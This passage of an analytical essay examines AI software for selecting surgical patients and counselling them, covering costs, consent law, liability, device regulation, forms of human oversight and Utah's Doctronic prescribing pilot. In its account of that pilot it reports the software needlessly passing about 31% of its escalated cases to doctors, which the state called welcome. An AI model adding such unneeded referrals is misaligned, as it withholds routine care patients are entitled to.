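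Bognini, Oko and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally*, found 40 studies of such arrangements. Only the hernia trial was randomised, and they rated 19 of the other 39 at critical risk of bias. They conclude that non-specialists can safely perform common, simple operations, but they excluded clinical decision-making from their review. *Economics of Task‐Shifting in Surgery* adds that non-specialists in poorer countries often work without supervision, so they may also have to decide whether to operate.

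This record gives a strong reason to train more people to operate and a weaker one to let them select patients without help. If AI supplied that help, it would complement task-sharing, but the two would conflict if they drew on the same budget. *Economic evaluation of expanding inguinal hernia repair among adult males* estimates that hernia repair in Sierra Leone costs $250 per DALY averted when associate clinicians perform it, compared with $411 when non-specialist doctors do. Clearing the country's backlog of hernias would cost $108 million over ten years.

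Robots compare poorly on this measure. According to *Surgical disparities and the robot* (2026), a current system costs about $2 million, plus $3,000 to $5,000 in supplies for each operation, while a set of keyhole equipment costs between $7,500 and about $92,000. At $250 per DALY prevented, spending the price of one robot on hernia repairs would prevent about 8,000 DALYs. Selection software is far cheaper because copying it costs almost nothing, although a hospital still needs electricity, computers and staff who can act on the results. The software would lose this advantage if companies sold it only as part of a robot.

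Telesurgery, in which a surgeon controls a robot from far away, also depends on this expensive equipment. In June 2025 a surgeon in Orlando, Florida, removed the prostate of a patient 17,000 km away in Luanda, Angola. *Surgical disparities and the robot* points out that the Luanda hospital was well equipped. In China, surgeons had performed more than 800 remote operations over 5G networks by early 2025, according to the news service ECNS.

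Telesurgery occupies the surgeon for the whole operation and requires a team beside the patient, so it lets surgeons work at a distance but does not add to the hours they have. A remote consultation takes minutes and may need only a telephone, which makes it a much stronger alternative to AI selection than telesurgery.

The political effects of selection software may be a greater danger than its cost, because a health ministry that has installed it might feel less pressure to train and pay staff. Failing to train and pay associate clinicians would be a particular loss, since they are more willing than doctors to work where shortages are worst. *Equivalence between physicians and associate clinicians* cites a survey of medical students in six African countries in which only 4.8% intended to practise in rural areas. A ministry could reduce the danger by installing the software only where it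 also pays someone to perform the surgery.

### Selecting patients whom nobody can treat

An operation requires an anaesthetist, a theatre, sterile instruments and a bed, as well as someone to perform it. If any of these is missing, finding more suitable patients only lengthens the queue. Suppose a hospital selects 50 patients a week but can perform only 40 operations. If software finds ten more patients each week, the waiting list grows by 20 a week instead of ten.

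South Africa has this kind of bottleneck. Bizcommunity's *New digital surgery-scheduling tool helps SA healthcare beat the clock*, which promotes a commercial product, reports that 30,600 patients were waiting for surgery in April 2026 in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg. It also reports that the country has about three anaesthetists per 100,000 people, most of them in private practice. Studies at Pietersburg Hospital in Limpopo found that the hospital cancelled up to 44.5% of planned operations, most often because emergencies needed the theatre.

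Better selection could free some of this capacity. Nelson Mandela Academic Hospital in the Eastern Cape cancelled 14.4% of its planned operations, and one of the main avoidable causes was that staff discovered too late that a patient was unfit for surgery. Software that checked records a few weeks earlier might have let the hospital give some of those slots to other patients. The hospital also cancelled operations because it lacked anaesthetists, which the software couldn't have changed.

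The shortage of anaesthetists is worse elsewhere. *Global anaesthesia practice using inguinal hernia surgery as a tracer condition* reports about 0.3 anaesthetists per 100,000 people in low-income countries. Africa and Southeast Asia have 48% of the world's population but only 15% of its anaesthesia workforce, according to *Anaesthesiologists’ perspectives of the need for nurse anaesthetists in South Africa*. Other staff can take over some of the work, but Bognini and colleagues found only five relevant studies, with conflicting results. Hernia repair largely avoids the problem because it can be done under local anaesthetic. In the Sierra Leone trial, only one of the 229 men needed ketamine as well. A hospital without an anaesthetist could therefore treat many of the hernias that software found, but few of the bowel cancers.

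ASOS-2, a large African trial, shows that a good prediction can achieve little when a hospital can't act on it. In *Enhanced postoperative surveillance versus standard of care to reduce mortality*, Biccard, du Toit and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned hospitals to give either usual care after surgery or closer monitoring of high-risk patients. The 332 hospitals, in 28 countries, recruited 28,892 patients. Staff calculated each patient's risk from age, general health and the type, severity, urgency and reason for the operation.

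The risk score worked. In hospital, 5.6% of high-risk patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.2% of low-risk patients. The high-risk group made up a fifth of patients and 87% of the deaths. Hospitals in the monitoring group then tried to give high-risk patients as many of five extra measures as possible:

- a ward with a higher level of care
- more frequent checks by nurses
- a bed visible from the nurses' station
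- permission for relatives to stay
- a bedside guide to complications

The overall death rate was 1.3% with or without the extra measures. Among high-risk patients, it was 5.9% in the monitoring group and 5.4% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The hospitals had trouble delivering the measures. At the hospitals that supplied staffing data, a nurse typically looked after eight patients by day and 12 at night. By the stricter of the trial's two definitions, only 40% of hospitals in the monitoring group gave the package properly to more than 80% of their high-risk patients. Some clinicians distrusted the score when it contradicted their view. Biccard and colleagues couldn't tell whether closer monitoring was ineffective or whether staff noticed complications but lacked the means to treat them. The pandemic also stopped the trial at less than half its planned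 size, and the result is compatible with anything from 31% fewer deaths to 33% more.

ASOS-2 tested care after surgery, not patient selection before it, and used a simple risk score. But a more accurate AI model would have faced the same obstacles, because the score had already identified the group in which most deaths occurred.

Counselling depends less than patient selection does on whether the hospital can operate. A patient who can't have surgery locally may still want to know what is wrong, whether it is dangerous and where else to go. An LLM that explained only the operation would not help this patient much.

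### The charge of a double standard

Critics can accept all four premises and still object that poor patients would get AI while rich patients kept their surgeons. Bognini and colleagues report that specialists, patients and policymakers similarly fear that task-sharing will create a two-tier system in which less specialised staff give poorer care. ECNS quotes Peiling Yap, chief scientist at the non-profit HealthAI, as warning that without coordinated regulation and infrastructure, medical AI could widen the gap between wealthy and under-resourced hospitals.

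The usual reply is that withholding a useful tool also harms people. Keeping software out of a district with no surgeon doesn't bring a surgeon there. *Surgical disparities and the robot* similarly argues that surgeons in rich countries can't reasonably use robots while telling colleagues in poorer countries to do without them. It recommends "sequencing, not prohibition", where trained staff, working theatres and basic equipment come first.

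Many surgeons who work with severe shortages want AI tools. For *Artificial intelligence for surgical care in war-torn Sudan*, Suliman, SeedAhmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 specialists during the country's armed conflict. All 20 thought that AI could help to sort patients and allocate scarce resources, and saw a need for it in diagnosing injuries where hospitals lack scanners or pathologists. But 18 mentioned the lack of training, and 15 worried about reliability and about who would be liable for a mistake.

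The interviews provide evidence of demand for AI but not of its benefit. In the team's survey of 185 surgical trainees, only 9.4% had used AI in clinical work, so many opinions about it probably came from reading and hearsay. Among those in hospitals affected by the conflict, 78.3% reported unreliable internet and power, and Suliman and colleagues call for tools that work offline. They didn't ask patients, or health workers in places with no surgeon, who might be less confident about overruling a machine.

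The reply answers the case for banning AI in poor districts, but part of the objection still holds. A district without a surgeon can reasonably use software that a London hospital would reject as too inaccurate, because its patients have a worse alternative. That doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence about how accurate the software is. A company that tested its product in Boston and sold it in Malawi without testing it there would be applying an indefensible double standard, and Chu's wound app shows what could go wrong.

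The objection also assumes that poor patients get the inferior option, which isn't always true. In the Sierra Leone trial, staff with lower formal qualifications had better results. A government that uses AI while it trains more staff is easier to defend than one that uses AI as a reason to stop recruiting.

### Three places to try the argument

The table applies the argument to a district hospital with no surgeon, a waiting list in a rich country, and an emergency with no outside contact. Two of these need separate rows because the answer depends on whether anyone present can operate.

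| Situation | Does the argument justify AI selection? | Does it justify AI counselling? |
|---|---|---|
| District hospital where an associate clinician operates | Yes, as a second opinion, if a trial shows that it improves the clinician's choices | Yes, for explaining the options |
| District hospital where nobody operates | Only for choosing whom to refer, if another hospital can treat them | Yes, if it covers what the patient can actually get |
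| Waiting list in a rich country | No, if the software can refuse patients | Yes, while patients wait for the surgeon |
| Isolated emergency where someone can operate | Possibly, as advice from software that works offline | No, except as an interpreter |
| Isolated emergency where nobody can operate | No | No |

Suppose a man with a hernia comes to the district hospital. The associate clinician can feel the hernia and repair it under local anaesthetic, but may be unsure whether the man's breathlessness makes the operation too dangerous. Software could record details of his heart and lungs, estimate his risk and suggest sending him to a larger hospital. If a remote surgeon can answer the question that afternoon, the clinician should ask the surgeon. The case for AI is stronger when the surgeon can't be reached for a week, and stronger still if the software has performed well on patients from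 that district.

The same software could do more harm on a rich country's waiting list. Suppose it selects 95 of every 100 patients who need an operation and refuses the other five. In a district where none of the 100 would otherwise have had surgery, it helps 95 people and leaves five no worse off. In England, nearly all 100 would eventually have seen a surgeon. The software might shorten the wait for 95 of them, but the other five could lose an operation that the surgeon would have offered. It could still help by adding overlooked patients to the list or moving urgent ones up, as long as it didn't remove anyone.

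A rich country has more alternatives to AI, such as paying for extra clinics or sending patients to a less busy hospital. In some rural areas family doctors remove appendices, though *Strategies and Recommendations to Improve Accessibility of Essential Surgery in Rural Settings* describes task-sharing there as a small part of surgical care. If the bottleneck is theatre time, faster selection only moves patients from one queue to another. AI counselling is easier to justify because it adds to what patients get. Someone waiting months for surgery can ask an LLM questions and still discuss the decision with the surgeon.

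In the emergency, a general doctor with some experience of opening an abdomen is treating a patient with a stomach wound in a besieged hospital. The doctor has no telephone connection to reach a remote surgeon, and it is too late to train anyone. An LLM running on a laptop could help the doctor think through whether to operate. The doctor hardly needs the advice if the patient will almost certainly die without surgery. It would matter most when the doctor can't tell whether the wound has reached the bowel, which is also when a wrong answer could do the most damage. Tests on patients' written records are weak evidence of how well an LLM would do here.

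The patient may be unconscious or have only minutes to decide, so the doctor should do the explaining, with software translating if doctor and patient share no language. If nobody present can operate, a recommendation for surgery is useless. The software might still help a nurse choose antibiotics or decide whether to risk an evacuation, but those uses would have to be justified separately.

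## Who is responsible when selection or counselling is delegated

Even where a shortage of surgeons justifies using AI for selection or counselling, someone has to answer to the patients it harms. Who that is depends on whether a surgeon delegated the task. A surgeon who delegates a task to another person or to software remains answerable for the result, as when a surgeon lets an app explain hernia repair and then confirms the patient's consent. In substitution, software does the task without any surgeon's involvement. For example, a clinic without a surgeon might let an LLM tell patients whether they need an operation. This is substitution even if the LLM is the same one the surgeon's app uses.

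When a task delegated to software goes wrong, the patient knows to ask the surgeon, who has to justify using the software and explain the decision. The hospital or an insurer normally pays if the care was negligent. When software substitutes for the surgeon, there may be no clinician whose conduct a court can examine. The patient has to argue that the hospital or health ministry was careless in installing the software, or that the company sold a defective product, and either claim needs technical evidence that few patients can get. An organisation then has to explain the decision, and it may have only the software's score as an explanation.

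A surgeon has delegated a task to software only if they agreed to hand it over, know roughly how well the software does it, and can take a case back. If any of these conditions isn't met, the software has substituted for the surgeon, even if the surgeon's name is at the foot of the letter.

### Consent law in Britain

The leading British case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), concerned childbirth. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her baby had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she believed that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby got stuck and suffered brain damage. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material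 if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

Software that only lists every complication above a certain percentage would not meet this standard. The judges required a dialogue with the patient. They held that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, and that doctors don't fulfil their duty by overwhelming patients with technical detail or getting a form signed. An LLM that asked a violinist about her work before describing the risks of hand surgery would come closer to such a dialogue than a leaflet does.

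The judges also distinguished working out which treatments are suitable from deciding which risks to discuss, two jobs that surgeons usually do together. The first takes professional skill, so a court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. That test does not apply to the second, because the patient is entitled to choose which risks to run. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court added that professional judgement determines which alternatives count as reasonable. A hospital whose selection software agreed with most surgeons might therefore satisfy the law on selection but still fail in its duty to counsel the patient.

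Scarcity is a weak defence for failing to counsel a patient. The UK Supreme Court rejected the objection that consultations are too short for counselling, saying that the law must oblige even hurried doctors to have the discussion. The law makes an exception for patients who need urgent treatment and can't make a decision, for example because they are unconscious.

The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* allows doctors to delegate part of the consent process, such as giving detailed information about an operation. They remain responsible for making sure that, before treatment starts, the patient has had the necessary information, time and support, and has consented. The delegate must have suitable training and feel competent to do the task.

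The General Medical Council's *Delegation and referral* defines delegation as asking a colleague to take responsibility for care. A doctor who delegates properly is accountable for the choice of colleague and the instructions, but not for the colleague's own mistakes, because the colleague shares accountability. Software can't share accountability, so if surgeons could claim the same exemption after delegating to an LLM, no professional would be accountable for its mistakes.

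The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* partly closes this gap. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and whoever created, tested or updated a system, whether a developer, an employer or a doctor, remains responsible for that work. It remains unclear who is responsible for a decision that no doctor took.

The Royal College of Surgeons of England sets a stricter standard for surgeons. Its guide *Consent* (2018) assigns the discussion of options to the surgeon responsible for the patient or, if that isn't practical, to an experienced member of the surgical team who is qualified to provide the treatment. Surgeons may supply booklets and websites, but must satisfy themselves that the patient has understood the information and can use it. The guide predates LLM counselling, but by its standard an app could prepare a patient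 for the discussion or go over the details afterwards, as Consent-GPT would. A surgeon would still have to discuss with the patient whether to operate.

The Medical Council of New Zealand, which regulates doctors, has addressed AI more directly in its *guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*. It tells doctors to obtain consent for the use of AI itself in some situations, and not to use AI in ways that impersonate a doctor.

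### Pennsylvania's reversal

Pennsylvania's highest court forbade delegation in 2017, but the state's legislature permitted it just over four years later. The 2017 case began when Steven Toms, a neurosurgeon, injured an artery while operating on Megan Shinal's brain tumour. She sued, arguing that he had not properly explained a less aggressive operation. His physician assistant had answered some of her questions, and the parties disputed whether the jury could consider what the assistant had told her.

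In June 2017 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in *Shinal v Toms* that physicians could not delegate the duty to provide the information needed for informed consent. According to *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent*, the court reasoned that physicians need a direct, two-way exchange with the patient. An accurate app would not resolve this concern, which was partly about what the surgeon learns from the conversation. The ruling was four to three, and Robeznieks reports in *Informed-consent ruling may have “far-reaching, negative impact”* that Justice Max Baer, dissenting, saw no legal support for requiring the surgeon to give the information personally.

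The Pennsylvania Medical Society (2021) campaigned for a law to reverse the ruling, and the governor signed it on 30 June 2021. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2021) lets a physician delegate obtaining consent to a "qualified practitioner". The term covers other physicians, trainees, physician assistants, nurse practitioners, midwives and certain registered nurses. A qualified practitioner must know the patient's condition and the procedure, and work under or with the physician. Patients can insist that the physician answer their questions or obtain the consent.

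The list does not include software, so a human practitioner in Pennsylvania would still have to obtain the consent. A surgeon could presumably give the patient an app to use at home, much like a leaflet.

The Pennsylvania law also does little for patients rejected for surgery by software. It requires consent before surgery and certain other procedures, so it doesn't apply if no procedure takes place. A patient wrongly refused an operation would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. British law protects these patients somewhat more, because a doctor who recommends painkillers instead of surgery may still have to mention surgery as a reasonable alternative.

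### When the software is a medical device

If selection or counselling software counts as a medical device, its maker has to meet a regulator's safety requirements before selling it. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software under four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as the patient's notes.
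- It advises a health professional.
- The professional can check the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency now generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

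A program that read referral letters and showed a surgeon its reasons could be exempt from device regulation. It would lose the exemption if it analysed CT scans or rejected referrals by itself. A chatbot that told patients whether to have surgery wouldn't qualify either, because the exemption only covers software that advises health professionals. Software for general patient education, however, isn't usually a device. The exemption gives companies a reason to describe their products as advice for clinicians, even if they expect to sell them to hospitals with no clinician free to review that advice.

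In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is normally a medical device that an independent body must assess. The EU AI Act classifies such AI as high-risk. Makers will have to design it so that people can oversee it, and hospitals will have to assign competent staff to do so. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties by a year, to August 2028.

The EU AI Act has a separate high-risk category for systems that triage emergency patients or help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The amendment postponed the rules for this category to December 2027. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role. It isn't settled whether a public hospital's selection software falls into this category.

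In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. In 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI. The Royal College of General Practitioners told the commission that the current framework was fragmented, with responsibility split between several bodies and inconsistent advice on which tools to adopt.

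### Disclosure and the right to a human decision

Several US states have added their own rules, but most apply to only part of the problem. Since 2025, California has required a licensed professional to make the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. The law covers insurers, so it doesn't stop a hospital from using its own software to turn down a referral.

A second California law, also in force since 2025, applies to counselling. A hospital or clinic that uses generative AI to send patients clinical information must tell them so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. Since January 2026, California has also prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed clinician is providing the advice. Since the same month, Texas has required health providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, allowing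 more time to do so in emergencies. Utah, by contrast, has waived some of its rules for pilot projects.

A patient who knows that software wrote a message can ask for a doctor, but one may not be available. The same problem limits a stronger right in Kenya, which has far fewer surgeons per person than Britain or the United States. Under its Data Protection Act of 2019, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means. An organisation that makes such a decision must notify the person in writing, and the person can ask for a new decision that isn't solely automated. The Act was not written for surgery, but its wording could cover an automated refusal of surgery. In a district without a surgeon, a nurse might have to reconsider the case, and the patient would gain little if the nurse only ran the software again.

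### Following or overruling the software

When AI advises a clinician, most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. If a tool becomes standard practice, a doctor may also be negligent for ignoring it, so a surgeon could face a claim for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice.

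An experiment suggests that doctors are usually safer from malpractice liability when they follow AI advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a fictional malpractice case. A hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor either followed this advice or chose the other dose, and she came to harm.

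US adults rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision as follows, out of 7:

| | AI agreed with the dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants judged the doctor's decision more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the doctor gave. German doctors also judged a nonstandard dose more harshly when it went against the AI's advice. If people judge surgery in the same way, a surgeon who operates on a patient the software rated unfit takes a legal risk, while one who refuses to operate can cite its rating in defence. That could make wrong refusals harder to correct. But all the participants judged a harmful treatment, so the experiment doesn't show how they would judge a harmful refusal.

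*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that a US liability doctrine works differently when AI advises patients directly. Under this doctrine, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. A company whose chatbot bypasses doctors would find it harder to argue that warning them was enough. Etkin and Joralemon also argue that clinicians may have to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from AI. For a surgeon, that could mean checking whether a chatbot has told a patient to stop taking a blood thinner.

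Courts have had few chances to settle these questions, but complaints have begun. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a report from September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals involving AI in 2025 and one in the part of 2026 it covers.

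### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who bears the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the reputations of the technology and its builders.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key tank, and the operators, misled by other readings, switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but designers had given them a poor control room and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

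In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues tested whether the public would blame surgeons in this way. In 2020 they asked 2,191 people in 78 countries who was most responsible in each of five stories about robotic surgery that harmed a patient.

| What happened | What the surgeon did | Whom people blamed |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cut a major blood vessel | Made all the decisions | That surgeon, 67.6% |
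| A robotic telescope gave false information | Made all the decisions, relying on the telescope | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A robot misplaced a screw in the spine | Planned the operation correctly and supervised | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned, but the pain got worse | Recommended surgery and supervised | Surgeon, 45.6%; hospital, 19.2%; manufacturer, 13.7% |
| A robot couldn't manage a complication during pancreatic surgery | Referred the patient | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

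In the last story, Jamjoom and colleagues classed the robot as making every decision, yet a third of respondents blamed the surgeon. The researchers interpret this as support for the moral crumple zone. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the surgeon had referred the patient to the robot, which respondents may have considered a decision. The hip story is more relevant to patient selection because nothing had gone wrong technically and the surgeon's main contribution was to recommend the operation. People who blamed the surgeon may have been judging that recommendation.

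People don't automatically blame the surgeon when a machine clearly fails. In a separate survey, *Robotic surgery*, 61.8% blamed the manufacturer for a malfunction outside the doctor's control. A surgeon seems more likely to be blamed when there is no obvious fault, as when selection software gives a plausible but wrong answer. Jamjoom and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and a website that paid them a dollar each, and respondents had to choose one main culprit, so the percentages may not match how a jury would divide the blame.

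Hospitals and companies could agree beforehand who is responsible for each task. In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) propose standard terms for surgical robots, modelled on those used in international trade. A contract for selection software could likewise specify who checks refusals of surgery and who tests each update. It would not bind the patient, who could still sue the hospital or the company.

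### A refusal that nobody reviewed

Suppose a 70-year-old woman in England has bowel cancer that a surgeon could remove. Her family doctor mentions in the referral letter that she cares for her husband, who has severe heart failure. The hospital's software attributes the heart failure to her and estimates her risk of dying from the operation at 22%. The hospital's limit is 10%, so the software sends a letter calling her "not suitable for surgery" and closes the referral. Nobody at the hospital reads it. She dies of the cancer eight months later, and her death raises no suspicion because the software had rated her as very ill.

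This is substitution, and the family's strongest claim is probably against the hospital, which let software close referrals without any check. If the head of surgery approved that arrangement, he or she should answer for it. A surgeon who had never heard of the software made no decision about the patient, and blaming that surgeon because his or her name was on the letter would create a moral crumple zone.

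The company's liability depends partly on its instructions. If they required a clinician to review every refusal, the hospital misused the product. If the company sold the software as a replacement for review, the claim against it is stronger, but the family might still have to prove negligence. It is unclear whether Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, covers software sold on its own. A new EU directive, which doesn't apply in England, covers such software if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases.

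An explanation might have saved her, because if the letter had given severe heart failure as the reason, she or her family doctor could have corrected the mistake by telephone. UK data-protection law gives people the right to contest a significant decision made solely by automated means and to have a person intervene, but she could use that right only if she knew that software had made the decision. If the hospital had refused her under a rule for rationing theatre time, she might have challenged the rule. The judges in *Montgomery* noted that decisions about allocating resources are generally an institution's responsibility and open to challenge under public law.

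The family must also prove that the refusal caused her death. English courts ask whether she would probably have survived with proper care, and in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords declined to award damages merely for a reduced chance of recovery. The family can therefore succeed if surgery cures 65% of patients like her, but the claim for her death is likely to fail if it cures only 40%. If software wrongly refused surgery to 100 patients with a 40% chance of cure, about 40 people whom surgery would have saved would die, yet each family could lose its case this way. Regulators would have to act on the pattern, because compensation claims might never reveal it.

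If a hospital assigns a surgeon to approve the software's refusals at a rate of 120 an hour, the surgeon has 30 seconds for each, too little to compare the software's summary with the referral letter. Formally, this is delegation, and the surgeon has approved each refusal. A court could find the surgeon negligent for missing a mistake in the summary, although the hospital set the pace.

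## Forms of oversight and how well they work

A surgeon who has 30 seconds to approve each refusal oversees the software in name only. How well oversight protects patients depends on when clinicians review decisions, how many they review, and what information they have.

Oversight takes five main forms. In prior review, a clinician approves each AI decision before it takes effect. In retrospective review, a clinician checks decisions afterwards. A sampling audit is a retrospective review of only some decisions, often a random 5% or 10%. In escalation, the software passes a case to a human when set conditions are met. Outcome monitoring tracks what happens to patients after a decision, regardless of how the decision was judged at the time.

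| Form of oversight | What it can catch in selection | What it can catch in counselling | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Wrong offers and wrong refusals, before they affect anyone | Errors in written material, or in answers that staff approve one by one | Facts missing from what the reviewer reads |
| Retrospective review of every case | A wrong refusal, in time to reopen the referral | A missing risk, in time to ring the patient before surgery | Harm that happens before the check |
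| Audit by sampling | Mistakes the software makes repeatedly | Topics it often leaves out | Most individual errors |
| Escalation | Cases that meet a rule for doubt or danger | Signs of fear or confusion, or a request for a person | Confident mistakes |
| Outcome monitoring | Harm from decisions that looked reasonable | Regret, and operations that patients hadn't understood | Harm to patients whom nobody follows up |

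Prior review looks the safest, but its safety depends on what the reviewer reads. In the bowel cancer example, the software recorded the husband's heart failure as the patient's. A surgeon who opened the referral letter would have seen the mistake, while one who read only the software's summary would probably have approved the refusal. Barone and colleagues describe a study in which ten physicians compared summaries written by LLMs with summaries written by medical experts. The physicians rated the LLM's summary as equivalent in 45% of comparisons, better in 36% and worse in the remaining 19%.

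Reviewing answers before the patient sees them is rarely practical in a live conversation, although staff in the Fudan trial did approve each one. A hospital can instead approve the list of risks and alternatives beforehand and read transcripts afterwards. If a patient talks to the software two weeks before an operation, checking the transcript the next day is almost as good as prior review.

Escalation works badly if it relies only on the software's own confidence rating, because software can misread a letter and still report high confidence. Better triggers depend on facts that staff can check, such as a conflict between the letter and the medicines list. The simplest rule is to send every recommendation to refuse surgery to a clinician.

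### Refusals that nobody sees again

If a patient is wrongly offered surgery, staff who see them before the operation can still stop it, but a patient wrongly refused may never see anyone who could correct the mistake. A hospital that counts only complications and complaints will therefore learn mostly about operations it shouldn't have offered. If it responds by making its selection software stricter, it will refuse more people, and its figures will improve even if some of those refusals are wrong.

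Appeals help individual patients but are a poor measure of how often the software is wrong. If a hospital wrongly refuses ten patients and only one appeals, it learns of one mistake out of ten. Patients with a telephone, some education or a persistent relative are also likely to appeal more often. Patients who appeal need a stated reason for the refusal, a free way to reach a person, and a fresh examination by a clinician.

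To find the other nine mistakes, somebody has to contact the patients who didn't complain. A health worker can ask whether their symptoms have got worse, whether they have needed emergency care, and whether another hospital has operated on them. Patients nobody can reach should count as unknown rather than as doing well. If a nurse reaches 70 of 100 refused patients and learns that two have died, the death rate appears to be 3%. If half of the other 30 have also died, the actual rate is 17%.

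Follow-up shows what happened to refused patients but not whether surgery would have helped them. To assess that, a surgeon could examine a random sample of these patients without knowing the software's reason for refusal. This would also avoid the problem at Stanford, where physicians recorded their own decision in only 17% of SCM Navigator's cases.

### Utah's pilots

Regulators in Utah are testing whether human review can be withdrawn in stages. Their pilots cover prescriptions and therapy plans, not surgery. Under a 2024 law, the state can agree not to enforce certain licensing rules against a company that follows an approved safety plan.

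The first medical pilot began in January 2026. Software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The software then checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor.

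The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay (2026) describe a similar scheme for Nolla Health, whose app began prescribing acne treatments in October.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
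|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Renews existing prescriptions | Starts and renews acne creams and gels |
| Prior review | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampling after that | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Condition for moving on | Named measures, but no pass mark | 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" |

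A hard stop is a fact that rules the drug out and requires a physician, such as pregnancy.

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported a stricter version of Doctronic's rule, in which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews. A single count of 250 patients across 190 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug.

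Press accounts also differ on whether doctors are still involved. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that the renewals happened without human oversight, and Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, wrote in July that the chatbot renewed prescriptions without a doctor. But the Associated Press story that Constantin cites, published by ABC News as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), reported that doctors were reviewing every refill and that the company expected to automate fully soon. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* still placed the pilot in its first phase. The state's documents from the spring agree, so the claims of unsupervised renewal appear to describe what was planned rather than what was happening at that time.

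### How often doctors agreed with Doctronic

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Between them, the first and second physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

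The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Physicians thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%. For every 1,000 requests, the first physician questioned about 65 renewals and the software needlessly sent about 87 patients to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

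The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks because only the cases that the first physician questioned went to a second, whose opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Doctronic would miss the 95% that Utah later required of Nolla if judged by the 91% figure, but would meet it if judged by the 97% figure.

The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software had not asked about a stomach ulcer, the reviewer might not have known to ask either. The sample was small, and the state has since arranged an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. The comparison is useful, but doctors who read the same incomplete file can agree on the wrong answer.

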